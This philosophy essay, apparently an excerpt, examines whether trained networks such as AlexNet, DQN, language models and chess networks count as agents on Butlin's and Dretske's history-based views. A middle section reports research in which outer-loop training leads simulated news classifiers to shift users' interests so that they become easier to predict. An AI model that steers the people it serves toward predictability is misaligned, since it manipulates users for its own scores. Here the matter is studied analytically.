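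Buckner's solution is to define a state's content as the property that the state would indicate better if the system's own error correction changed it. When his three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers reliably, but she was very likely to learn the difference once she noticed her mistakes. On this definition, her concept already meant "cat", so she was wrong about the tiger.

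Buckner requires the system to detect its own errors, which it can do by making predictions. If someone takes a plastic decoy for a duck, they expect it to quack and have feathers. When it doesn't, they have evidence of a mistake without anyone telling them it isn't a duck. Changes in the system that reduce such surprises tend to last. Buckner uses a model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, that learns by predicting the next state of its own input.

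His theory can also make a dispute about content testable. Ravens hide food more cautiously when another raven is watching, but they may only be responding to the direction of its gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner first taught ravens to use a peephole to find food that someone else was hiding. When the ravens later hid food near an open peephole and heard recordings of another raven, they behaved as if they were being watched, although there was no gaze to follow. Buckner concludes that the ravens had been representing seeing, because they responded the same way to a new sign of it. Some sceptics disagree.

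Buckner says that a theory of content should not rely on networks that learn from labels, because whoever supplies the correct answer has already decided what counts as an error. This is a more specific version of the objection that AlexNet's content comes from people. AlexNet's states changed in response to mistakes during training, but only because the labels identified those mistakes. AlexNet had no further expectations about how a panda would behave or look, so it could not have discovered that a toy panda was not a panda.

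One of Buckner's examples makes this distinction harder to make. The psychologist William James learned to tell claret from Burgundy by practice, and Buckner supposes that he practiced by trying to predict the labels on the bottles. AlexNet does something very similar. The difference may be that James could read the labels himself and connect them with everything else he knew about wine, whereas the training program compared AlexNet's answers with the labels for it. If this difference is the important one, Buckner is objecting more to a system's inability to check labels itself than to the use of labels.

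The case for content of this kind is weaker still after training, when AlexNet's weights no longer change. Buckner considers frogs that keep snapping at pellets no matter how often the pellets turn out not to be flies. He denies that the frogs' internal state has the more ambitious content "fly", which would make every snap at a pellet a mistake. A trained AlexNet would likewise classify the same picture of a toy panda as a panda every time.

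Buckner's definition concerns what a state would come to indicate "if it is revised at all", but Buckner also requires the system itself to be able to improve. Engineers could restart AlexNet's training, but they would have to provide both the training program and the new labels. AlexNet's states would change to match those labels. If labellers called toy pandas pandas, further training would make AlexNet more confident in classifying toy pandas as pandas, and the content assigned by Buckner's definition would be closer to "what labellers call a panda" than to "panda".

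Buckner allows for several levels of content, including a simpler one that comes from the kind of learning Dretske described and doesn't require a system to correct its own errors. AlexNet's states could have content at this level, and so could the bird's if it only ever connects redness with pecking. The bird's states would have content at a higher level if it noticed that some red things don't taste of food, and learned from this to tell pellets from plastic beads.

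## Whether supervised and reinforcement learning differ enough to separate agents from non-agents

Butlin denies that AlexNet is an agent on the grounds that it was trained by supervised learning. But engineers could train the same network on the same images by reinforcement learning, and its weights would change in much the same way. If the network trained this way were an agent, the difference between the two kinds of learning would seem too slight to separate agents from non-agents. If it were not, something other than the kind of learning would have to separate them.

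### Classification as one-step reinforcement learning

The variant of AlexNet described earlier, which is told only whether its chosen label was right, uses one-step reinforcement learning. The network samples a label from its output probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes this as training a classifier with a black box that takes an output and returns a number. *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback* (2025) points out that the learner never sees the correct label.

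Supervised learning pushes the network's scores in the direction e_y − p, where p is the list of probabilities the network gives to the categories and e_y is a list with 1 in the correct category's place and 0 everywhere else. The logarithm of p_y, the probability of the correct category, rises fastest in this direction. This is the error signal from the earlier panda example with its signs reversed.

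In the one-step game, the network earns 1 with probability p_y and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is simply p_y. Training should push the scores in the direction that raises p_y fastest. The rate of change of a logarithm is the rate of change of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so the rate of change of p_y is p_y times the rate of change of its logarithm. The two updates are therefore:

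- Supervised learning: e_y − p
- Reinforcement learning: p_y(e_y − p)

For a single picture, the supervised and reinforcement learning updates point in the same direction and differ only in size. The reinforcement learner can't calculate its update directly because it doesn't know which category is correct, so it usually uses a method called a policy gradient, which multiplies the reward by the change that would make the chosen label more likely. The table applies this method to the earlier panda picture.

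| Label chosen | Chance of choosing it | Reward | Push on "bear" | Push on "panda" | Push on "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bear | 0.66 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| panda | 0.24 | 1 | −0.66 | +0.76 | −0.10 |
| dog | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all choices | | | −0.16 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Supervised learning | | | −0.66 | +0.76 | −0.10 |

A correct guess produces the same change that the label would have produced, and a wrong guess produces none. Engineers often subtract a fixed amount, called a baseline, from every reward so that wrong guesses also change the weights. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) explains that this leaves the average update unbiased and can make individual updates much less erratic. With a baseline of 0.5, choosing "bear" lowers its score by 0.17 and raises "panda" by 0.12. It also raises "dog" by 0.05, because the reward shows only that "bear"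 was wrong.

The two kinds of training do differ when an update combines many pictures. Suppose the network gives the correct label for a second picture a probability of 0.90. Supervised learning pushes up the correct score by 0.76 for the panda picture and 0.10 for the second one, a ratio of nearly eight to one. Reinforcement learning pushes them up by 0.18 and 0.09 on average, or about two to one, so it gives relatively less weight to the picture that the network is less likely to label correctly.

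*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) compared the two kinds of training on pictures of handwritten digits. A network that learned from rewards alone made more errors than one that learned from labels. Letting it guess many times for each picture reduced the noise in its updates but did not close the gap. A modified rule that gives more weight to unlikely guesses that succeed closed about half of it. The kind of training therefore affects how well a classifier learns, but both kinds have the same optimum, in which every correct label has a probability of 1. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the loss that AlexNet used from the aim of maximising accuracy, by replacing each probability with its logarithm.

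### Choices that do not change the next situation

Butlin can accept this comparison without calling the reward-trained classifier an agent, because he holds that systems for solving multi-armed bandit problems are "not generally agents". In these problems, a system repeatedly chooses among several options that give random rewards, and has to learn which option gives the highest reward on average.

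The one-step classifier faces a contextual bandit problem, in which each choice comes with an input, such as a picture, but the inputs are independent of one another. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits* (2020), like Butlin, distinguishes this from full reinforcement learning by whether actions influence the environment, which they do only in full reinforcement learning. The classifier's answers affect only the reward, so it has no further consequences to learn about.

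The bandit case shows that, on Butlin's view, replacing labels with rewards is not enough to make a system an agent. Agency depends on whether training is sensitive to how the system's outputs affect its later inputs. Butlin's summary, that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning doesn't, is therefore too simple by his own argument.

The more accurate version fits researchers' usage less well, because they count contextual bandits as reinforcement learning and call the systems that solve them "agents", as *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits* does. But this usage may not reflect a settled idea of what an agent is. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field has standard mathematical models of environments, including bandits, but none of agents.

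Bandit problems also contain something close to instrumental value. Suppose one machine always gives 5 points, and a second gives either 7 every time or 2 every time, with equal probability. Over ten plays, the first machine gives 50 points. A player who tries the second machine once, and stays only if it gives 7, earns either 70 or 47 points, or 58.5 on average. That first try earns half a point less on average than playing the first machine, so it is worthwhile only because the player can use the result to choose a machine for the other nine plays.

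However, trying the machine changes what the player knows, not the machines themselves. In most bandit algorithms, the programmer also supplies the rule for when to experiment, so the system does not learn that experimenting is useful. A system might learn this by playing many such games with its earlier results among its inputs. It would then be learning to exploit an effect of its outputs on its later inputs, and Butlin's word "generally" allows us to count it as an agent.

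### Learners that come to influence their inputs

AlexNet was trained on a fixed collection of pictures, so its training couldn't show what a supervised learner does when it can influence its own inputs. The earlier example, in which a program supplies easy pictures after wrong answers, suggested that a learner trained in the ordinary way would not exploit that influence. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in very simple settings in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*.

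In one supervised test, a learner predicts two numbers at each step. Both vary around zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is exactly zero at the next step, so a poor prediction now can reduce later errors.

The reinforcement learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so the learning rule counted only the present reward. Defecting always gives the higher present reward, and a learner passes the test if it defects.

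Plain learners almost always passed both tests. They did not learn to accept worse results at one step to get better ones later, even though doing so would have improved their results overall. This supports Butlin's claim that a system's outputs can affect its inputs without the system learning to exploit the effect.

Krueger and colleagues got different results when they added an outer loop, a second process that selects among learners or adjusts them based on their performance. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel. At intervals, copies of the best-performing fifth replace the worst-performing fifth, and the process randomly alters settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, learners often failed the tests, although the reward and loss were unchanged.

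Selection can favour cooperation because each learner's choices affect its own later rewards. In a population of cooperators that each earn 0, a learner that switches to defecting earns 0.5 at first. If it defects again, it earns −0.5, which is less than the cooperators earn. Selection can therefore preserve cooperators even when it is based on only one step's reward, because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated on the previous step too.

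In two further experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues separated this effect from selection over longer periods. The right-hand column applies Butlin's requirements.

| Training | Result | Sensitive to instrumental value? |
|---|---|---|
| Present reward only, no outer loop | Almost always defects | No |
| Outer loop that adds up the reward over several steps | Can learn to cooperate | Yes |
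| Outer loop that copies the best of a population | Often cooperates if the population is large | Probably, because the effects of earlier choices help decide which learners survive |
| Q-learning for the present reward only, no outer loop | 10 of 30 learners mostly cooperated, from a specially arranged start | Probably not, because its function is to promote immediate reward |

The Q-learning result is the hardest to classify. These learners averaged the immediate rewards for each action. Since they usually repeated their last action, most of the rewards for cooperating came after cooperation, and most of those for defecting came after defection. The averages for the two actions could then stay almost equal, and some learners went on cooperating, although every Q-learner defected without the special start. The averages included information about the effects of earlier choices, as they do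 in Monte Carlo control. But Butlin also requires learning to have the function of promoting feedback over an episode, and this learning did not.

Krueger and colleagues also weakened the effect of an outer loop by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's cooperation benefited whichever learner came next. In most cases this reduced cooperation nearly to the level of plain learners, though with 10 learners and selection at every step, they still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. This drop is good evidence that learners had been cooperating because cooperation improved their own later situations.

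The tests involve only one or two adjustable numbers, so they show what can happen but not how often it happens in practice. A simulated news service is closer to real classifiers. A small network was trained with supervised learning to predict which of 10 types of article a user would click, and the service displayed an article according to its predictions. Seeing an article increased users' interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return.

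Krueger and colleagues built these effects into the simulation, so even the plain classifier changed its audience. Adding population-based training made predictions improve faster and changed users' interests more. Once accuracy passed 60%, it also shifted the audience more than the plain classifier did at the same accuracy. Moving classifiers between audiences did not solve the problem in this simulation, perhaps because the audiences had grown too different for the same recommendations to suit them.

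A classifier doesn't become an agent on the instrumental view just because its outputs shape its later training data. The plain news classifier may drive away users whose clicks are hard to predict and become more accurate as a result, but that effect isn't why it learned to make those recommendations. If selection among copies preserves classifiers partly because they made their audiences easier to predict, however, this effect helps explain what the surviving classifiers recommend. A system could then be an agent even though every adjustment within each copy came from supervised learning.

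Butlin holds that either learning or selection can produce goals, so he has a reason to accept that engineers made the news classifier an agent by keeping the best of 20 copies. Many people will hesitate to accept this. The result shows that one can't judge a system by its innermost learning rule alone. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post, extends the discussion of outer loops to engineers' own tuning of a training set-up. Such tuning would still not have made AlexNet sensitive to instrumental value, because its answers had no effect on which pictures came next.

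### Whether a shared update rule removes the distinction

Rothschild's claim that supervised learning also underlies game-playing systems raises a broader doubt about whether the type of learning can separate agents from non-agents. His 2026 draft describes where systems other than classifiers get their learning targets. A language model's target is the next word in an existing text. For many image generators, engineers add random noise to a picture and the network learns to predict the noise. A game-playing system's targets come from later experience, such as the result of the game or the system's own estimate at a later step. In each case, training adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between an output and a target.

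Rothschild doesn't claim that this makes the systems alike in every respect. He grants that almost any learning problem can trivially be described as supervised, and finds it significant only that networks can actually solve these problems in that form. He also treats supervised learning as one component of a larger system. His draft is about human learning and doesn't argue that classifiers are agents or that game-playing systems aren't.

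A shared update rule is compatible with Butlin's distinction if the feedback carries different information, as with Q-learning and the policy gradient. *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits* notes that a contextual bandit multiplies the update by the present reward, while REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient method, multiplies it by the total reward from the current step onwards.

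In the earlier hallway game, an update that uses only the immediate reward never strengthens the tendency to climb to the attic, where the chest is. An update that uses the total discounted reward, which is 9, strengthens that tendency a lot after a visit to the chest. Both updates change the weights by the same formula, but only the total depends on where climbing led.

If a shared rule removed the distinction, the agency of animals would be in doubt too. Rothschild quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who says that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature". Rothschild agrees that nature provides no labelled training sets, but suggests that brains may construct something similar from experience. He cites evidence that dopamine signals in mammals track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as temporal difference learning does. If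 he is right, a rat may learn to run towards food partly through supervised learning, but that would be no reason to deny that it runs in order to get the food.

One could still object that the difference is too small to separate agents from non-agents. In Q-learning, the difference is the value of the discount factor, γ, which an engineer can set anywhere from 0 to 1. Climbing is eventually worth 10γ and leaving is worth 1, so the system learns to climb only if γ is above 0.1. A system with γ at 0.05 learns to leave, as does one with γ at zero. On the instrumental view, the first can be an agent and the second can't, even though they behave identically.

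The best reply is to change the size of the prize. If the chest held 30 points, climbing would be worth 1.5 to the system with γ at 0.05, and it would learn to climb. With γ at zero, no prize in the attic would affect what the system learns, however large it was. The two systems therefore leave the hallway for different reasons, and they behave differently in other games. This shows that the boundary at zero marks a real difference in what a system can learn, though it doesn't prove that agency begins where γ rises above zero.

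### Language models

Butlin argued in a 2022 article that next-word predictors such as GPT-3 were not agents. They were trained on fixed text, so a prediction could not affect the words that came after it. In use, a model adds each word it produces to its own input, so choosing a word that makes a better continuation possible could be useful. But Butlin argued that a model cannot learn to do this by training on fixed text.

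A model trained to predict the next word may still need to consider what could come later. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, gives the example of chess, where finding the best next move probably requires thinking several moves ahead. The post distinguishes thinking ahead from valuing later outcomes. Butlin similarly says that looking ahead isn't agency if it only improves the prediction of the next word.

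It is less clear whether reinforcement learning on single replies makes a model an agent, because the answer depends on what counts as one output. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this training as a contextual bandit problem, in which the prompt is the input and the whole reply is one choice. On this description the model is not an agent, because its reply doesn't affect the next prompt. Osband instead trained a small language model with each token, or word-like unit, as a separate action. Each token then changes the input for the next, and a reward at the end of a reply can make the tokens that led to it more likely.

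Butlin says that some translation programs compare several complete sentences before producing any of them, and he counts the whole sentence as their output. A chatbot that settles each word before choosing the next seems better described as producing each word as a separate output. Even then, the task has to give early words some instrumental value. In Osband's task, the model had to repeat a sequence backwards. The correct token at each place depended only on the original sequence, so no token was worth producing for the sake of a later one.

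Training on tasks with many steps gives a clearer result. Suppose a language model learns to repair programs and is rewarded only if the program works at the end. Running a test earns no reward, but it puts an error message into the model's next input, which can show what to change. The whole reply affects the next input, so the problem of how to divide up the outputs doesn't arise. If training strengthens the habit of running tests because it leads to working programs, Butlin's view implies that the model is an agent. His 2022 verdict doesn't apply to such a model, even if it began as a next-word predictor.

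Judging agency by behaviour instead of training requires different evidence. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) asked whether language models' outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They found the models' behaviour in games suggestive but inconclusive. On Butlin's view, a model whose behaviour was too erratic to pass that test could still be an agent, provided it had learned to produce some of its outputs because of their consequences.

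## Whether an agent needs a particular history

If whether a language model is an agent depends on how it learned, then two models can behave identically while only one is an agent, because only that one learned in the right way. Dretske and Butlin both accept results of this kind, since they hold that agency depends on past learning. The alternative is that agency depends only on what a system is like now.

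### Dennett's challenge

Dennett (1991) challenged Dretske on this point in *Ways of Establishing Harmony*. As Butlin reports the objection, it is unclear why learning has to establish the link between surroundings, internal states and behaviour when evolution or design could do so. A chick might hatch with the connection between seeing red and pecking that the bird in the earlier example had to learn. The two birds would peck at the same pellets, and the same thing would happen in their brains, but Dretske's theory would count only the trained bird's pecking as action.

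Dretske could answer with his later argument about plants. The trained bird pecks at red because its own earlier pecks were rewarded, whereas the chick, like the scarlet gilia, responds as it does because that response helped its ancestors. Dretske can therefore agree that evolution and design produce links as good as learned ones, but still hold that only learning gives the individual a reason of its own. However, this assumes that an individual's reasons must come from its own lifetime, which is close to what Dennett was questioning.

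Butlin offers a different justification based on autonomy, meaning independence from what a system's designers knew. To cover things without designers, he extends this to independence from the information that went into a thing's initial form. The chick's pecking reflects only the information it hatched with, whereas the trained bird's pecking also reflects what it has learned. He admits that a full justification needs more.

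Autonomy could mean having learned something that wasn't built in, or still being able to learn. Suppose two birds have learned to peck at red for food pellets, but only one can still learn. If the pellets turn bitter, that bird will stop pecking at red and the other will go on, although its habit is just as independent of its genes. Living animals that have learned can usually still learn, but when engineers stop training a network and put it to use, it keeps what it has learned and can't learn more.

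### Frozen and copied networks

Four cases test how much a system's history can matter. Three involve a network with AlexNet's trained weights: the original after training has stopped, a copy loaded from a file onto a second computer, and a network whose weights match by chance. The fourth is Swampman, a perfect replica of a person that forms by accident. Butlin denies that any version of AlexNet is an agent, so the last column replaces AlexNet's weights with those of DQN, the network that learned to play video games.

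| Case | Dretske's conditions | Instrumental view, using DQN's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after training | Met, because the network did learn | Still an agent |
| File copy | Met only if the original's learning counts | An agent only if the original's learning counts |
| Same weights by chance | Not met | Not an agent |
| Swampman | Not met when he first appears | Not an agent when he first appears |

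Butlin considers defining agents as things that can learn to produce outputs for their instrumental value. DQN would then be an agent before its first game and stop being one when engineers freeze its weights. He prefers to define an agent as whatever performs actions, and actions as outputs with the right kind of cause. On this definition, a frozen DQN is still an agent because its earlier learning explains its moves. He argues that a theory of agency needs an account of action in any case, since some of what agents do, such as a startled jump, is not action.

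In the hallway game, the first climb to the attic was random, so it was not an action. Once the system has learned to rate climbing above leaving, a climb made for that reason is an action. Butlin accepts that agency develops gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what the system does. This fits awkwardly with a theory of minimal agency, which is supposed to separate agents from everything else. The instrumental view includes no threshold for how much of the system's behavior learning must explain.

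Suppose engineers freeze the system, so that it no longer learns, and then remove the chest. It will climb to the empty attic in every game from then on, and on Butlin's view each climb is still an action. A person who walks to a shop that closed yesterday is also acting, but she would soon stop going back. *Discovering Agents* counts a system as an agent only if it would adapt, so its test excludes the frozen network. That test has an awkward result too, because if an engineer switched off learning between two moves, the system would no longer be an agent when it made the second, even if the same weights produced both moves in the same way.

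A file copy is a harder case for a history-based view. Dretske's second condition requires the system to learn, and a computer that has just received AlexNet's weights has learned nothing. Butlin says that his claims are about particular implementations, not algorithms, and the copy is a new implementation. On a strict reading, the copy is not an agent even if the original is. But computers copy weights every time they load a saved network, so this reading implies that a frozen DQN would permanently lose its agency if its computer restarted, which is hard to believe.

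It is better to let the original's learning count for the copy. The first clause of the instrumental view requires outputs to result from a process that includes learning, but doesn't require that process to take place in the same machine. The copy's weights result from the original's training, and would have been different if that training had gone differently.

This answer makes Dennett's question more pressing, because it lets a system inherit agency from something that learned before it existed. *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot* (Dennett, 1994) describes a similar plan for Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Cog was to go through an artificial infancy in which it would learn, for example, not to bump its elbows. The team could then build some of what it had learned into the next model, Cog-II, as innate equipment. If Cog-II's inherited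 skills produce actions, a follower of Dretske has to explain why a chick's inherited pecking isn't an action. One possible reason is that an individual learned Cog's skills, whereas natural selection shaped the chick's pecking across a population in which no individual needed to learn anything. That explanation preserves the distinction but gives up the idea that an agent's reasons come from its own life.

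### Chance-made networks and Swampman

The odds of getting AlexNet's weights by chance are tiny. If a computer filled the network with random numbers, the probability that all 60 million parameters would have even the correct sign, positive or negative, would be one half to the power of 60 million, or about 1 in 10 to the power of 18 million.

A network whose connections were set by chance could, against these odds, sort pictures as well as AlexNet does. But nothing would have selected its connections for sorting pictures, so on a history-based view it would have no function, and calling a panda a bear would not be a mistake unless someone put the network to use. Few people will object to this conclusion about a classifier. It is harder to accept about a DQN produced by chance, which would make every move that the trained one makes but, on this view, would not be trying to score.

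The philosopher Donald Davidson described the human version of this case in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp, and by coincidence a physical replica of a living person forms there. Butlin accepts that this Swampman would not immediately be an agent, and thinks this is correct. So if Swampman walked out of the swamp, flagged down a car and asked for a lift, none of these would be actions. This is probably the least attractive consequence of the view.

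The best argument for requiring a particular history concerns error. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, imagines having a heart attack just as his replica, Swampman, appears. Lalor's heart is malfunctioning because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood and his is failing to do so. Swampman clutches his chest in the same way, but the organ inside it has no history of selection. One could call it a failing human heart or a healthy organ of some other kind, and its physical structure doesn't settle which. When Swampman first appears, then, there seems to be no non-arbitrary standard by which he could do badly, and he would not be an agent if agency requires one.

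Lalor thinks Swampman could acquire the necessary history very quickly. Suppose Swampman starts to wave a hand in front of a fly. He would soon stop if the fly were not there, but instead he keeps waving and follows it with his eyes. Lalor argues that by then the states controlling his hand are about the fly. Evolution and learning are only the usual ways of bringing an organism into harmony with its surroundings, and he suggests that a single act might do the same on a smaller scale. His argument is about content, but it would make Swampman a much smaller problem for a theory of action that requires a history, because he might lack agency only for a moment. It would not help a DQN formed by chance with frozen weights in the same way, since success or failure could not affect which of its connections last.

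Buckner's theory bases content on a system's ability to correct its own errors. A replica of an adult could notice its mistakes and learn from them, so its states could presumably have content from the start. A frozen AlexNet can't do this, despite its long training. A similar theory of agency could require that a system be able to learn from consequences, without requiring that it has already done so.

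Defenders of history-based theories of content often reply that intuitions about Swampman are weak evidence against these theories, because the theories are empirical and not analyses of what people mean. This reply helps Butlin less, because his case against Dretske began from the impression that AlexNet is not naturally described as an agent. If that impression counts as evidence, so should the impression that Swampman acts when he flags down a car. Butlin could say that ordinary judgements are more reliable about things that exist, such as AlexNet, than about imaginary ones such as Swampman.

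Dennett is unsympathetic to history-based theories, but he refuses to use Swampman against them. *Get Real* (Dennett 1994) compares the question about Swampman with asking physicists whether something that attracted iron, but lacked the internal structure of a magnet, would be a magnet. They would have more important things to worry about than what to call it, because in their theory the attraction and the structure go together. Elsewhere he dismisses as "origin chauvinism" the idea that a perfect duplicate of a person would lack consciousness because of where it came from, and compares it to thinking that an indistinguishable fake Cézanne must be a worse painting. But he is discussing consciousness there, and a function is less mysterious than the supposed difference between a person and a perfect duplicate. Whether a heart is failing does seem to depend on what hearts are for.

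### Copying choices instead of weights

Dennett's reason for ignoring Swampman doesn't apply to systems that engineers can build. One such system is a mimic, a network trained by supervised learning to make the choices a reinforcement learner would make. In the hallway game, the list of correct answers has two entries: climb in the hallway, and open in the attic. A network trained on this list will reach the chest as reliably as the Q-learner that supplied the answers.

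Butlin denies that the mimic is an agent. Its moves are on the list because they are useful, but its training only compares each output with the listed answer, as AlexNet's does. He therefore regards talk of instrumental value as an "interpretative gloss" on what the mimic learns. If the chest were removed before training and the list kept, the mimic would still learn to climb, because its training never involves the attic, whereas a Q-learner starting afresh would learn to leave.

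This argument runs into a problem with file copies. If the Q-learner had learned to leave, a copy of its weights would leave too, and so would a mimic trained on its choices. The consequences of climbing affected both the copy and the mimic only through the original Q-learner. If the original's learning makes the copy an agent, Butlin needs to explain why it doesn't also make the mimic one.

He could say that being an agent depends on the process that formed the weights. Q-learning formed the copy's weights, and the file transfer only moved them, whereas supervised learning formed the mimic's. This distinction is principled, but it has a strange result in an extreme case. If a mimic with the same design happened to end up with exactly its teacher's weights, it would be identical to the copy, and both would behave as they do because of the same discoveries about the chest, but only the copy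 would be an agent.

Dennett discusses a related case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a giant table. He points out that navigators rely on tables of answers calculated beforehand, and that this shows foresight rather than mindlessness. Witty replies in a table would still be the product of intelligence, though we might not be able to tell whose by inspecting the machine. Similarly, the mimic's moves result from intelligent choice, but its teacher may have done all the choosing.

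Anian Ruoss and colleagues (2024) built something close to a mimic in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*. They took positions from 10 million recorded games and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters on the resulting 15 billion or so estimates. To play, the network rates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without searching through later positions. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only about 2300 against other programs.

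The network's moves in a game affect the positions it meets next, but its predictions during training did not affect what it saw next, so on the instrumental view it is not an agent. Stockfish probably isn't an agent either, because it mainly plans using rules of chess that its programmers supplied, and Butlin holds that planning with a supplied model is not enough for agency. There is therefore no clear agent from which the network might have inherited agency, which makes the case less troubling for Butlin than a mimic of DQN would be.

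When several moves all seemed certain to win, the network could keep switching between them without finishing the game, since it had no record of its earlier moves and the training estimates didn't favour quicker wins. This weakness comes from the estimates rather than from supervised learning, because a Q-learner with a discount factor of 1 wouldn't favour quicker wins either. It is therefore not good evidence that the network wasn't trying to win.

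### Looking inside the network

Under a rival account of action, we would ignore the network's training and look at how it produces each move. If it moves a knight because it has worked out what the knight can do next, the move seems instrumental however the network was built. We can't tell from a chess rating whether the network does this, because a player might do very well by recognising good positions without considering what follows.

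In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for direct evidence of look-ahead in the network that proposes moves for Leela Chess Zero, without the search that normally accompanies it. This network keeps separate activity for each square. When the researchers replaced the activity on one square with activity from a slightly different position, the effect on the chosen move was unusually large if that square was the destination of a good later move. A simple probe trained on the network's internal activity also identified the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

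These results come from positions chosen because they have a single clear best line, so they don't show that the network looks ahead in every position. Diogo Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, found that look-ahead in the same network varies considerably with the position, but can extend up to seven moves ahead and involve more than one possible line of play.

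Leela is a poor example for separating history from present processing, because it learned by playing against itself and Butlin could count it as an agent on those grounds. A purely supervised network, such as the one Ruoss and colleagues trained, would be a harder case if it turned out to look ahead in the same way. Butlin would say, by the reasoning he applies to language models, that the network looks ahead only to predict Stockfish's estimates more accurately. That explanation describes what training rewarded, but in a real game the network would still choose a move partly because of where the move leads, and many people would call that acting for a purpose.

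Butlin objects mainly that accounts based on present causes have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN. Neither does much reasoning, since each passes its input through its layers only once. But he thinks the two produce their outputs for very different reasons, and that DQN has more in common with systems that plan. The chess results weaken this objection somewhat, because they show that a single pass can involve more reasoning than it seems to. However, Q-learning doesn't require DQN to represent later states.

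One could reply that DQN's numbers represent future reward and AlexNet's represent categories. But on Dretske's theory, what a state represents depends on how the system learned, so this reply still depends on history. An account of agency that appeals only to present causes will probably have to deny that DQN is an agent unless it turns out to look ahead. The same would apply to a rat that runs down a familiar corridor from habit, without thinking of the food at the end. The account would also have to count hand-written chess programs as agents, since they look ahead, even though they have learned nothing.

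Butlin can count the rat and DQN as agents and exclude the chess program, but he has to accept that studying a system as it is now cannot settle whether it is an agent. Even a complete record of a network's weights and moves would not be enough, because a mimic could have the same weights and make the same moves. An investigator would need to know how engineers trained the network, and Swampman would have no history to find.
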